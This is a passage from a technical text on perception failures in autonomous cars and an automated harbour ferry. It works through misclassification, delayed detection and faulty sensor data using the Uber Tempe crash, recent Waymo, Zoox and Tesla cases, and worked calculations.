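The class assigned to an object determines how fast the software predicts it could move. Suppose a driverless car's software uses maximum speeds of 2 m/s for pedestrians and 7 m/s for cyclists. Over three seconds, a pedestrian could cover 6 m and a cyclist 21 m. A cyclist 10 m from the car's path and riding towards it at 5 m/s will reach it in two seconds, but if the software labels the cyclist a pedestrian, it will predict that the path stays clear for all three.

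The class also sets the safety margin. The ferry's designers might accept a clearance of 20 m from a buoy but want 50 m from a kayak. Suppose a kayak is 200 m ahead and 40 m to the right of the ferry's path, crossing toward it at 1.25 m/s, and the system classifies it as a buoy. The system predicts a speed of zero and a clearance of 40 m, which exceeds the margin for a buoy, so the ferry does not turn. But the ferry needs 32 seconds to cover the 200 m, and in that time the kayak covers 40 m and arrives in front of the bow. The 50 m margin for a kayak might have prevented this even with the predicted speed wrongly set to zero.

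### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence, in which "other" means an unknown object.

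| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left through lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
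| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Accounts of the crash differ on how the software classified the victim 1.2 seconds before impact, but the NTSB gives the classification as bicycle. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

Because the software discarded her motion history each time it changed her classification, it predicted after every change but the last that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software combined that history with a goal assigned to the class, such as travelling along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane. The forecast therefore switched between a stationary object and one moving in the same direction as the car, while she was walking across the road from left to right. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round her on the right, the side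 she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds, that plan was no longer possible.

Braking was further delayed because Uber had designed the software to suppress it for one second after detecting an emergency. Engineers worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake at full force if that would only make a collision less severe. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

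Wrong forecasts had already used up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds before impact when the software suppressed braking for one second, although the suppression has attracted much of the attention. The software also allowed braking to increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, this limit would have let it reduce the vehicle's speed of 19 m/s by only about 2.5 m/s during the next second.

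The NTSB found that the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, was the operator's distraction. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. The car reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, but its software could not assign the goal of "crossing the road" to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Under ISO 21448, this was a functional insufficiency. It was foreseeable because Uber trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, and its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

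### Waymo's construction zones

Software can also misclassify a stretch of road. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter construction zones on freeways and drive through them at speed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists 13 incidents and refers to others. In six of the 13, on April 11 and 19, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. In the other seven, all on May 18, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

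CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* attributed the incidents to software that repeatedly failed to recognise closures and construction zones. That explanation fits the Phoenix incidents. For the Bay Area, the recall notice adds that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The notice joins the two causes with "and/or" and does not specify which applied in each of the seven incidents.

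The repair depends on whether the car mistook a closed lane for an open one or recognised the closure but ranked it below another danger. More training images of cones and closure signs help only with the first failure. Waymo's update addresses both, and also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. All the company's vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software by June 29.

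### Who has to give way at sea

On the water, misclassifying another vessel can also lead a system to apply the wrong legal duty. Under Rule 15 of the COLREGs, when two power-driven vessels are crossing with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way. Rule 17 requires the other vessel to keep its course and speed. Rule 18 requires a power-driven vessel to keep out of the way of a sailing vessel, whichever side it comes from, although the rules on overtaking, narrow channels and traffic separation schemes can override this.

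Suppose a sailing boat in open water approaches from the ferry's port (left) side at 3 m/s. The boat is 300 m from the point where their courses cross and the ferry is 620 m from it, so both will arrive in 100 seconds. Because the ferry is using an engine and the boat is using only its sails, Rule 18 requires the ferry to give way.

If the ferry's software labels the sailing boat power-driven, it applies Rule 15 instead of Rule 18. Under Rule 15, the boat would have to give way because the ferry is on its starboard side, so the software holds the ferry's course and speed, as Rule 17 would then require. But Rule 18 actually requires the ferry to give way, so the sailor also holds course and speed under Rule 17. Both vessels then continue towards the same point.

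Under Rule 17, a vessel that is holding its course may act as soon as it is apparent that the other is not keeping clear, and must act once the other can no longer prevent the collision alone. So the wrong label need not lead to a collision if the developers have built this part of the rule into the software. But the ferry needs 120 m to turn clear, so its last chance to turn comes about 19 seconds before it reaches the meeting point. By then the sailor may be taking emergency action too, and the two actions can cancel out. For example, if both vessels halve their speed at the same moment, they still reach the meeting point together.

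Labelling a sailing boat as a motorboat is harmless when the boat comes from starboard, because the ferry must give way under either rule. In a trial that used only boats from starboard, the ferry would behave correctly every time despite the error. The reverse error, labelling a motorboat from port as a sailing boat, makes the ferry give way when it should hold its course. This is usually less dangerous than failing to give way, but the motorboat will also be manoeuvring, and its skipper may find the ferry's turn hard to interpret.

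These legal categories do not match what a camera network normally learns. A boat with its sails up counts as power-driven if its engine is also propelling it. Rule 18 also gives priority over the ferry to vessels that are fishing, restricted in their ability to manoeuvre, or not under command, meaning that something exceptional prevents them from manoeuvring as the rules require. A trawler can belong to one of these categories and leave it within hours. Ships signal their status with lights and hoisted black shapes, which are only a few pixels across at long range. Many also broadcast it by AIS, but crews set it by hand, so it may be wrong.

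### What an accuracy figure hides

Becktor and colleagues' SHIPS dataset partly captures the legal distinction by separating sailboats with the sail up from sailboats with the sail down. Its other five classes are red buoys, green buoys, commercial vessels, leisure craft, and a joint class for people and kayaks. It has no class for vessels that are fishing or not under command. A standard network reached 97.58% accuracy on SHIPS.

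The network misclassified about 73 of the 3,036 test images. That is a good result, but it does not settle whether the classifier is safe for the ferry. Only 170 of the images show people or kayaks, the most vulnerable objects in the harbour. If all 73 errors fell on those images, the network would have failed on 43% of them with the same overall accuracy. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the overall accuracy alone cannot rule it out. Becktor and colleagues also warn that networks that do very well on a particular dataset get dramatically worse in real operation, with noisy images and unfamiliar objects.

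A confusion matrix shows which classes a detector mistakes for which others. Each row is a true class and each column is the label the detector assigned. The invented example below covers 1,000 objects and gives a weight in brackets for the harm each kind of error could do to the ferry or others.

| True class | Labelled kayak | Labelled buoy | Labelled motorboat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak (100 objects) | 80 | 15 (weight 100) | 5 (weight 5) |
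| Buoy (400 objects) | 25 (weight 1) | 370 | 5 (weight 1) |
| Motorboat (500 objects) | 10 (weight 5) | 5 (weight 100) | 485 |

The detector is right 935 times, an accuracy of 93.5%. Its most common error is labelling a buoy as a kayak, which causes the ferry to make a small detour. The weighted errors add up to 2,105, of which 2,000 comes from the 20 moving craft labelled as buoys.

Suppose the engineers retune the detector so that it reports a kayak on weaker evidence. It now labels only four kayaks and one motorboat as buoys, but it labels 70 buoys and 14 motorboats as kayaks. It still labels four kayaks and five buoys as motorboats. Accuracy falls to 90.2%, but the harbour is safer because the weighted total falls by more than two-thirds, to 665. The weights are guesses that someone has to defend, but a plain accuracy figure also contains weights. It counts every error equally, even though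 some errors are clearly worse than others.

### Unfamiliar objects at sea

Becktor and colleagues tested whether a classifier can separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. They ran the same network several times with a random 10% of its neurons switched off and compared the answers. They also used the size of the raw scores as a second signal. They measured the share of unfamiliar images that the classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The method improved this measure by 44.2% over the baseline on the SHIPS dataset. Some studies of the same problem swap the familiar and unfamiliar groups in this measure without saying so, which makes published figures hard to compare.

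This is a gain over an ordinary classifier, but it does not give the share of unfamiliar objects that are still mistaken for familiar ones. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the unfamiliar images came from six general collections, which include textures, house numbers and photographs of scenes. A house number differs from a ship far more than the paddleboards the ferry will encounter differ from kayaks.

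Christensen and colleagues avoided a fixed list of classes by giving camera images to vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of images and texts on the internet and can describe a scene in words. On a small sample of 40 harbour scenes, the models that answered in under ten seconds retained most of the understanding of slower, more capable ones. When choosing a short manoeuvre near a fire, the system also kept a greater distance than simple rules based only on geometry. In ten seconds, however, the harbour ferry travels 62 m, about half the distance it needs to turn clear. A model of this kind could help with a burning boat some way off, but it would be too slow for a kayak that first appears at 80 m.

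### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to use coarser classes. The patch of water that scored 40% for "kayak" and 35% for "buoy" would score 75% for "small floating object" and pass the threshold. The ferry could then keep the larger margin and allow for movement without knowing which of the two it was. For the sailing boat, however, a coarse class such as "vessel" loses the distinction that Rule 18 depends on. Giving way to everything from port would break Rule 17 whenever the other vessel is a motorboat. The best course is probably to slow down early, before there is any risk of collision and the question of who must give way arises. A detector can report both classes, so that the coarse class is used for the margin and the fine class for the legal duty once the evidence is strong enough.

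An "unknown" class helps only if the decision software treats unknown objects with caution. Uber's software had such a class, but it assumed that "other" objects were static and had no goal, and it considered them possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. A cautious version would assume that an unknown object might move in any direction at any plausible speed. The vehicle would then also slow down for plastic bags and patches of foam, and Uber suppressed braking for a second because it feared false alarms. Slowing down a little when in doubt, as Waymo's cars now do when they may be in a construction zone, is less disruptive than an emergency stop.

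Calibrated confidence would let the software weigh each possible error by its consequence. In the table, treating a kayak as a buoy has a weight of 100, and treating a buoy as a kayak has a weight of 1. If these are the only two possibilities, the ferry should assume a kayak whenever the probability of one exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. Suppose the true chance is 10% but an overconfident network reports 0.1%. The ferry then wrongly treats the object as a buoy, even though the true chance of a kayak is about ten times the threshold. The rule relies on small probabilities being accurate, which is difficult to check because the cases are rare.

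Calibration methods also do not reliably distinguish familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. A common method divides all the raw scores by a constant. Dividing by two lowers the score of the real buoy in the first example from 93.6% to 73.6%, which may be more accurate for familiar objects, but it lowers the tree trunk's score to 73.6% as well. The two differ in the sum in the denominator of the softmax formula, which is about 58 for the buoy and 0.14 for the trunk. One of the signals that Becktor and colleagues used is based on this sum. The ferry therefore needs a separate check to recognise unfamiliar inputs while under way.

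The best-supported remedy is to keep an object's motion history when its class changes. Uber made this change after the crash, and also allowed for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and braked in time to avoid her. The NTSB reports this result, but Uber produced it. The new software also classified her correctly, so the simulation does not show what keeping the motion history would have achieved alone. Keeping the history would not have been enough if the software had still assumed that bicycles follow their lane, so an object's measured movement also has to be able to override the path assumed for its class.

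The same principle would help with the kayak labelled as a buoy. At 200 m, a kayak crossing at 1.25 m/s moves about ten pixels across the image in one second, which is more than twice the width of the visible paddler and farther than a moored buoy would move. The software must first correct for the ferry's own motion, since a one-degree turn shifts the image by 29 pixels, so it will need several seconds and a good heading sensor to distinguish the kayak from a buoy reliably. It must also keep the measured velocity instead of setting it to zero because the label is "buoy".

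Keeping an object's motion history when its class changes can also cause errors. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the tracker links the new detection to the van's old track, it attributes the van's long stationary history to her. Requiring the classes to match would prevent this mistake, which may be one reason designers adopt the rule. A better safeguard is to link detections by position and size, and to make the velocity estimate less certain after a change of class without discarding it.

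## Missed and delayed detection

The difference between a missed and a delayed detection is partly one of degree, because adding a pedestrian to the world model a tenth of a second before impact is little more useful than never adding them.

### Four moments on the way to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and at 0 s enough of her is in view for a camera to record. The detector first reports her at 0.2 s, the tracker confirms her as a real object at 0.4 s, and the decision software receives the confirmed object at 0.5 s. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, distinguish computational latency, the time the computer needs to process the data, from algorithmic delay, the time that passes in the video before the algorithm determines that an object exists. A faster processor shortens only the computational latency, which is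 probably the smaller part of the delay in this example.

A parked van delays detection of whatever is behind it. This delay does not count as a detector error, because no sensor can measure what the van hides, but the car still has to allow for it by slowing down beside parked vehicles.

Once an object is in view, when it is first detected depends on how strong a signal it gives the sensor. *PEM* (2023) lists distance, size, partial occlusion and surface among the factors. Surface matters because dark or non-reflective materials weaken the lidar's returns. Apparent size depends on the viewing angle. Suppose the ferry's detector needs an object to be 20 pixels wide. With the camera described earlier, it could detect a four-metre kayak from the side at about 330 m. The same kayak pointing at the ferry is only 0.6 m wide and doesn't reach 20 pixels until it is 50 m away, which is less than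 the 120 m the ferry needs to turn clear.

Glare saturates part of the image, and fog scatters light and reduces contrast. Both shorten the distance at which the detector first detects an object. If fog cuts that distance from 100 m to 40 m, a car travelling at 15 m/s detects a stationary obstacle four seconds later. At sea, waves also return radar echoes, known as sea clutter. Radar software usually responds by raising the minimum echo strength that counts as a detection, so a ferry's radar may miss a kayak's weak echo until the ferry is close.

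The third moment depends on the tracker's confirmation rule, and the fourth on computing load. *ADPerf* (2025) rearranges the obstacles in lidar scans, for example by crowding them together, and measures whether detectors take longer to process them. At 20 scans a second, the computer has 50 ms for each. If a detector takes 70 ms and skips any scan that arrives while it is busy, it processes only every second scan, and a tracker that waits for three detections takes twice as long to confirm an object. Sensor data that are already old on arrival add to the delay.

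### How a detection rate turns into a delay

Many trackers require several detections in a row before they confirm an object, so that a false detection in one frame does not make the car brake. Suppose a tracker requires three in a row and the detector succeeds in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the other frames. Let *E*₃ be the average number of frames the tracker needs to confirm an object.

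To get three in a row, the tracker must first get two in a row, which takes *E*₂ frames on average. It then uses one more frame. With probability 1 − *p* this frame is a miss and the count starts again from zero, which costs another *E*₃ frames on average. So

*E*₃ = *E*₂ + 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*₃, which gives *E*₃ = (*E*₂ + 1)/*p*.

In the same way *E*₂ = (*E*₁ + 1)/*p*, and the average wait for a single detection is *E*₁ = 1/*p*. Putting these together,

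*E*₃ = 1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³.

If a tracker needs three detections in a row to confirm an object, a perfect detector takes three frames, or 0.3 s at ten frames a second. If the detector has a probability *p* = 0.9 of detecting the object in each frame, confirmation takes 3.72 frames on average, or 0.37 s. At *p* = 0.5 it takes 14 frames, or 1.4 s. Most of the extra wait comes from restarting the count after each miss. If the tracker accepted any three detections, with misses allowed in between, the average at *p* = 0.5 would be 3/*p* = 6 frames.

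The waits also vary a lot around the average. At *p* = 0.5, the tracker takes longer than two seconds in 21% of cases and longer than three seconds in 9%.

### Why misses cluster

The calculation assumes that misses in different frames are independent, which is wrong for a camera or lidar watching the same object. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, point out that successive frames are very similar, so a detector that fails on one tends to fail on the next. Mao and colleagues saw the effect in the delays of a standard detector. Most delays followed the pattern that independent misses would produce, but far more objects than expected had extremely long delays. They attribute these to "hard instances", objects that are persistently difficult for the detector.

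Two detectors with the same per-frame success rate can differ greatly in safety. Suppose both succeed 90% of the time. The first misses at random, and the chance that its tracker needs more than three seconds to confirm a pedestrian is less than one in ten million. The second detects nine out of ten pedestrians in every frame but misses the tenth, who is wearing dark clothes against a dark hedge, in every frame for three seconds. Its chance of such a delay is one in ten.

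Clustered misses also cause trouble after the tracker has confirmed an object, because the tracker drops objects that go undetected for too long. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed one frame in ten, independently at random, the chance of missing fourteen given frames in a row would be one in a hundred trillion. But low sun behind the stopped car could cause all fourteen misses during an ordinary evening drive.

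Motro and Ghosh describe a black car that a lidar detector missed for three frames, probably because it was far away and its paint absorbed the laser light. Before the misses, the estimated probability that the car existed was 99.9%. A tracker that assumes independent misses, each with a probability of 5%, would lower this to 11% after the third miss. Motro and Ghosh's tracker instead estimates separately whether an object exists and whether it is currently detectable. Three misses then suggest that the car is hard to detect, and the probability that it exists falls only to 87.5%. However, the tracker will also take longer to drop an object that has really gone.

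A perception system that drops an object's track too soon treats the object as new when it reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that in simulated motorway driving, when the system lost the car ahead for more than 0.4 s, braking began 0.6 s late on average because the controller treated the car as newly detected.

On May 8, 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stationary Zoox driverless taxi and fell beside it. The taxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox vehicles that were stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could proceed without continuing to detect a person lying right next to them. A test of how early the software detects pedestrians ahead would not have found this fault. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

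The length of the gaps in detection can matter more than the number of frames the detector misses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another with different patterns of missed detections. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. Even at low detection rates, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

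### What half a second costs the car

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², and that 0.5 s pass between an obstacle becoming visible and the moment braking starts. The car covers 7.5 m in that time and another 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking, 26.25 m in all. If a stationary obstacle becomes visible at that distance, the car only just stops in time.

Each further second of delay uses up 15 m of the braking distance. For an extra delay of *d* seconds, the car hits the obstacle at √(2 × 6 × 15 × *d*) m/s:

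| Extra delay | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 4.2 m/s (15 km/h) |
| 0.25 s | 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) |
| 0.5 s | 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) |
| 1 s | 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) |
| 1.25 s | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |

Impact speed rises with the square root of the delay, so the first tenth of a second adds more to it than any later tenth. At a delay of 1.25 s, the car reaches the obstacle just as the brakes take hold, so detection that late or later is no better than none. A detector that drops from *p* = 0.9 to *p* = 0.5 adds 1.03 s of delay on average, which is most of that 1.25 s. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similarly sharp limit in simulation, where collisions rose steeply once the added delay reached about 150 ms.

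The average delay can be safe even when many individual delays are too long. The pedestrian in the first example is 45 m ahead, so the car can wait 1.75 s before braking and still stop short of her. If the steps after confirmation take 0.13 s, the tracker has 16 frames to confirm her. At *p* = 0.5, confirmation takes 14 frames on average, but it takes more than 16 in 30% of cases, even if misses are independent.

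A car can also brake late for an object it detected on time if it misjudges the object's distance or speed. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups certain errors of this kind with missed detections, because both make a dangerous situation look safe. For example, if the software places an obstacle 7.5 m too far away, the car will brake half a second too late.

### What it costs the ferry

A ship has more time than a car to avoid a collision, but it also needs more. Suppose the ferry is travelling at 12 knots and a motorboat heads straight for it at 20 knots without giving way. The two close at 32 knots, or 16.5 m/s. The ferry needs 120 m to turn clear, which takes it 19 s.

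A remote operator may have to take over first. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels suggesting that takeovers can be expected to take more than 20 s even in simplified scenarios, and a survey suggesting that crews of conventional merchant ships may need minutes. They also cite a study in which having 20 s instead of 60 s to respond materially affected the outcome. The table's 20 s takeover time is therefore optimistic.

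| Distance at detection | Time to collision | Time to spare if the software turns the ferry | Time to spare if an operator takes over first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 61 s | 41 s | 21 s |
| 500 m | 30 s | 11 s | 9 s too late |
| 200 m | 12 s | 7 s too late | 27 s too late |

At 500 m the design works only if the software acts alone, so a fallback that calls the operator would fail when perception is late. The last row also shows a weakness in the ferry's worksheet, which requires every vessel to be in the world model by 200 m. That leaves 32 s for a kayak that is hardly moving but too little time for the motorboat. The requirement would be better stated as a time before collision. Forty seconds, for example, corresponds to about 250 m for a drifting kayak and 660 m for this motorboat.

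Waiting an extra second for the tracker can be fatal on the road but makes little difference to the ferry. A kayak that the camera cannot detect until it is 50 m away is a much bigger problem, and faster computers will not solve it. Ferry designers should probably address detection range first, with better cameras, a second type of sensor or a lower speed in poor visibility.

### What an average score leaves out

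Developers usually compare detectors by average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The score treats each video frame as a separate image. A detector that finds an object only in the second half of the frames where it appears therefore scores the same as one that finds it in every other frame, although the first may detect a pedestrian seconds later.

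Mao and colleagues deleted the first five detections of every object from a detector's output. Average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while their own measure of average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. At ten frames a second, the extra 4.8 frames would mean that the car crashes at about 9 m/s instead of stopping.

Choosing between real designs by average precision alone can also favour the one that is slower to find new objects. Some video detectors save computing time by analysing only key frames in full and estimating the rest from the motion in the image. With one key frame in ten, such a detector had an average precision of 0.613, against 0.567 for a detector that analysed every frame but had only half the training. Yet it was slightly slower to find new objects, with an average delay of 11.6 frames against 11.2.

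Some newer detection scores account for time. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) shifts each detection by the distance the object moves while the computer is working, so the same model scores better on faster hardware. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines the quality of a detection, its relevance to a possible collision and the time it took, because a later detection leaves fewer possible manoeuvres. Safety engineers still need the individual delays, especially the longest, although a single score makes detectors easier to compare.

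### Earlier detection or fewer false alarms

With a lower score threshold, a detector reports a faint kayak sooner, but it also reports more waves as kayaks.

The formula for the average wait until three detections in a row also applies to false detections. Suppose that at the present threshold the detector reports a real kayak in 50% of frames and a false one, at some patch of water, in 1%. Without a confirmation rule, that patch would cause a false alarm every ten seconds on average. With the rule, the average wait is 1,010,100 frames, or 28 hours. If engineers lower the threshold so that the detector reports the real kayak in 90% of frames and the false one in 5%, the tracker confirms the real kayak after an average of 0.37 s instead of 1.4 s, but it also confirms a false one every 14 minutes on average.

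This is not worthwhile for the ferry, which gains 6 m but will turn or slow down unnecessarily on many crossings. For the car, a second can make the difference between a full stop and a serious crash. The 28-hour figure is too optimistic, however, because false detections also cluster. Motro and Ghosh explain that they mostly arise from stationary features seen from a certain angle. A mooring post that looks like a paddler in one frame will therefore probably look like one in the next two.

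Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, note that a false alarm may have no effect on safety, may reduce the risk by slowing the car, or may create a hazard through sudden braking. Because the harm depends on how the car responds, designers can reduce it without moving the detection threshold, by having the car brake gently for a tentative object and fully only for a confirmed one. A car travelling at 15 m/s that slows at 2 m/s² during a one-second wait for confirmation and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 28.1 m, compared with 33.75 m if it doesn't slow during the wait. If the detection turns out to be false, the drivers behind have had to cope with only a slight slowing. Uber's test car in Tempe instead held back braking for a second.

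A better detector can reduce both delay and false alarms. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) plotted average delay against the rate of false alarms and found that its video-based method had a shorter delay than single-frame detectors at every rate. Whether such comparisons are fair depends on how false alarms are limited. Mao and colleagues show that if the limit is a minimum share of correct reports, a detector that becomes more confident about an object late in the video can meet it with a lower confidence threshold. Its measured delay then improves, although it was no better at the start. They propose limiting the number of false reports relative to the number of real objects instead.

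### Smoke, glare and the Zoox recall

In fog, smoke or glare, a car has to detect the objects that are obscured and also recognize that it can no longer see far enough. A world model that lists only objects has no natural way to record reduced visibility. If smoke hides a fire engine, the list may be empty, as it would be on a clear road.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed by Zoox, describes an unoccupied Zoox taxi that drove into an active fire scene on June 20, 2026. Heavy smoke obscured the scene, and no cones blocked it off. The taxi braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. After it reversed under the guidance of a remote employee, firefighters put cones across two of the three through-lanes. Zoox identified no injuries. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas.

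Zoox recalled the software in all 105 vehicles that had run it on public roads since April 23. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), the defect could let a vehicle enter an area of low visibility. When Zoox first filed with NHTSA on July 8, it had no new software ready and relied on measures to keep its vehicles away from active fires. It released an update to the whole fleet on July 15.

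The recall report leaves the field for the cause blank. The hard braking suggests that the software reacted to something, but too late to avoid entering the smoke. It may have detected the smoke late, or it may have ignored the smoke and reacted to an object inside it, which would need a different repair. Zoox says that the update "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so the software could apparently detect some smoke before. Zoox also says that it found no other event of this kind, which is mildly reassuring, but a fleet of 105 vehicles would encounter few burning buildings in two months.

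Smoke was a foreseeable triggering condition. Failing to detect it can lead to a crash, but also to a driverless taxi stopping among fire engines and getting in their way. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week earlier the top US vehicle-safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers.

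Tesla's Full Self-Driving provides more evidence on poor visibility. It is a camera-only driver-assistance system that requires a driver ready to take over, and it includes software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA also found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

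A failure rate cannot be calculated from these crashes, because NHTSA did not compare them with the number of trips through glare or fog that ended safely. It also believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more detailed figures in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). They include the time from when an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it, the time until it alerts the driver, and the maximum distance at which it detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Any developer could use the same list in its tests, and a ferry builder would only have to add rain, spray and sea clutter.

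### A model of overlooked hazards at intersections

The calculations so far cover one obstacle at a time. Popov, Strigini and colleagues built a model to estimate how often missed and late detections lead to accidents over a year of driving (*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, 2025). In the model, a car moves at random among eight states. Each state specifies whether the car is at an intersection or on the road between two, whether it is driving faster or slower than 15 m/s, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. The researchers used recordings of people driving at up to 80 km/h to estimate how often cars move from one state to another.

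In the model, a car either detects a hazard as soon as it arises or overlooks it. If the car overlooks the hazard, it may have an accident, or it may detect the hazard late and still cope with it or fail to. The model assumes that the time a hazard stays overlooked follows an exponential distribution, with averages from 0.8 s on a fast open road to 2.9 s at a slow intersection. It classes an accident as serious if the car was moving fast and minor if it was moving slowly.

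In the first of five studies, the decision software performed perfectly whenever hazards were detected promptly, and every overlooked hazard was detected before it could cause an accident. With one hazard in 1,000 overlooked, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours, just over a year of non-stop driving, was about 0.1%. With one in 10,000 overlooked, it was about 0.01%. For a given rate of overlooking, misses at high speed between intersections raised the risk of serious accidents most. Popov and colleagues conclude that developers should improve perception there first.

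Failures of the decision software did more damage. In the final study, Popov and colleagues varied several rates together and found that the result depended almost entirely on how often the software responded wrongly to a hazard it had detected on time. They conclude that the probability of overlooking a hazard matters a lot, but the delay in perceiving an overlooked hazard has a negligible effect.

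That conclusion seems hard to reconcile with the table of impact speeds, and the assumptions explain much of the conflict. In the final study, as in the first, no accident could happen while a hazard was still overlooked. The chance of an accident after late detection was also a fixed input, so a car that noticed an obstacle two seconds late was as likely to have an accident as one that noticed it after half a second.

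Comparing two of the other studies, however, suggests that perception errors account for a larger share of the accident risk as the decision software improves. With perfect perception and the less reliable of two versions of the decision software, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was 1.2%. It rose to 1.8% when the car overlooked one hazard in 10,000 and could have an accident before noticing it. With the more reliable software, the probability rose from roughly 0.1% to 0.6%, so overlooked hazards accounted for most of the risk.

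Assuming that one hazard in 10,000 is overlooked is also optimistic, as Popov and colleagues acknowledge. In their 2022 paper, they quote an accuracy of 80% to 99% per object for a good learned detector, or 100 to 2,000 misses in 10,000. Combining sensors and frames reduces the number of misses, but the size of the reduction depends on whether they fail together. The model is best for comparing designs and seeing which inputs deserve careful measurement. A developer should make the probability of an accident rise with the delay before using the model to decide how much delay is acceptable.

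## Lost, late and corrupted input data

A perfect detector would still miss a pedestrian if its camera had stopped sending images before she stepped off the kerb. Data can also arrive too late to be useful, or look normal when they are wrong.

### What the software receives

Perception software can detect a loose cable or a dirty lens only through the data it receives, so it helps to sort input malfunctions by their effect on those data. The examples below assume a camera that should deliver a frame every 0.1 s.

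| What arrives | Possible cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A cable comes loose | No new frame for several tenths of a second |
| An old frame, repeated | The camera's driver crashes and a buffer keeps supplying the last image | Successive images match exactly, down to the noise |
| A late frame | Another task occupies the computer | The capture time is too far in the past |
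| Frames out of order | One frame overtakes another in the software | A capture time is earlier than the one before it |
| A wrong timestamp | The camera's clock is 0.2 s slow | Moving objects do not line up with the lidar points |
| Part of a frame | Transmission stops halfway through the image | A block of the image is blank |
| Plausible but degraded data | Moisture forms on the lens | Contrast falls and distant objects appear later than usual |

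Frames that arrive out of order mainly distort the velocity estimate. Suppose a van drives away from a stop line at 15 m/s, and three successive frames show it 30, 31.5 and 33 m from the line. If the last two frames arrive in reverse order and the tracker ignores their timestamps, the van seems to move forward at 30 m/s and then backward at 15 m/s.

When only part of a frame arrives, the effect depends on which part is missing. The lower half of a forward camera's image shows the road nearest the car, so losing it hides the objects that need the quickest reaction. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) found in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* that both blind regions and late data significantly increased the odds of a collision in simulated intersection crossings.

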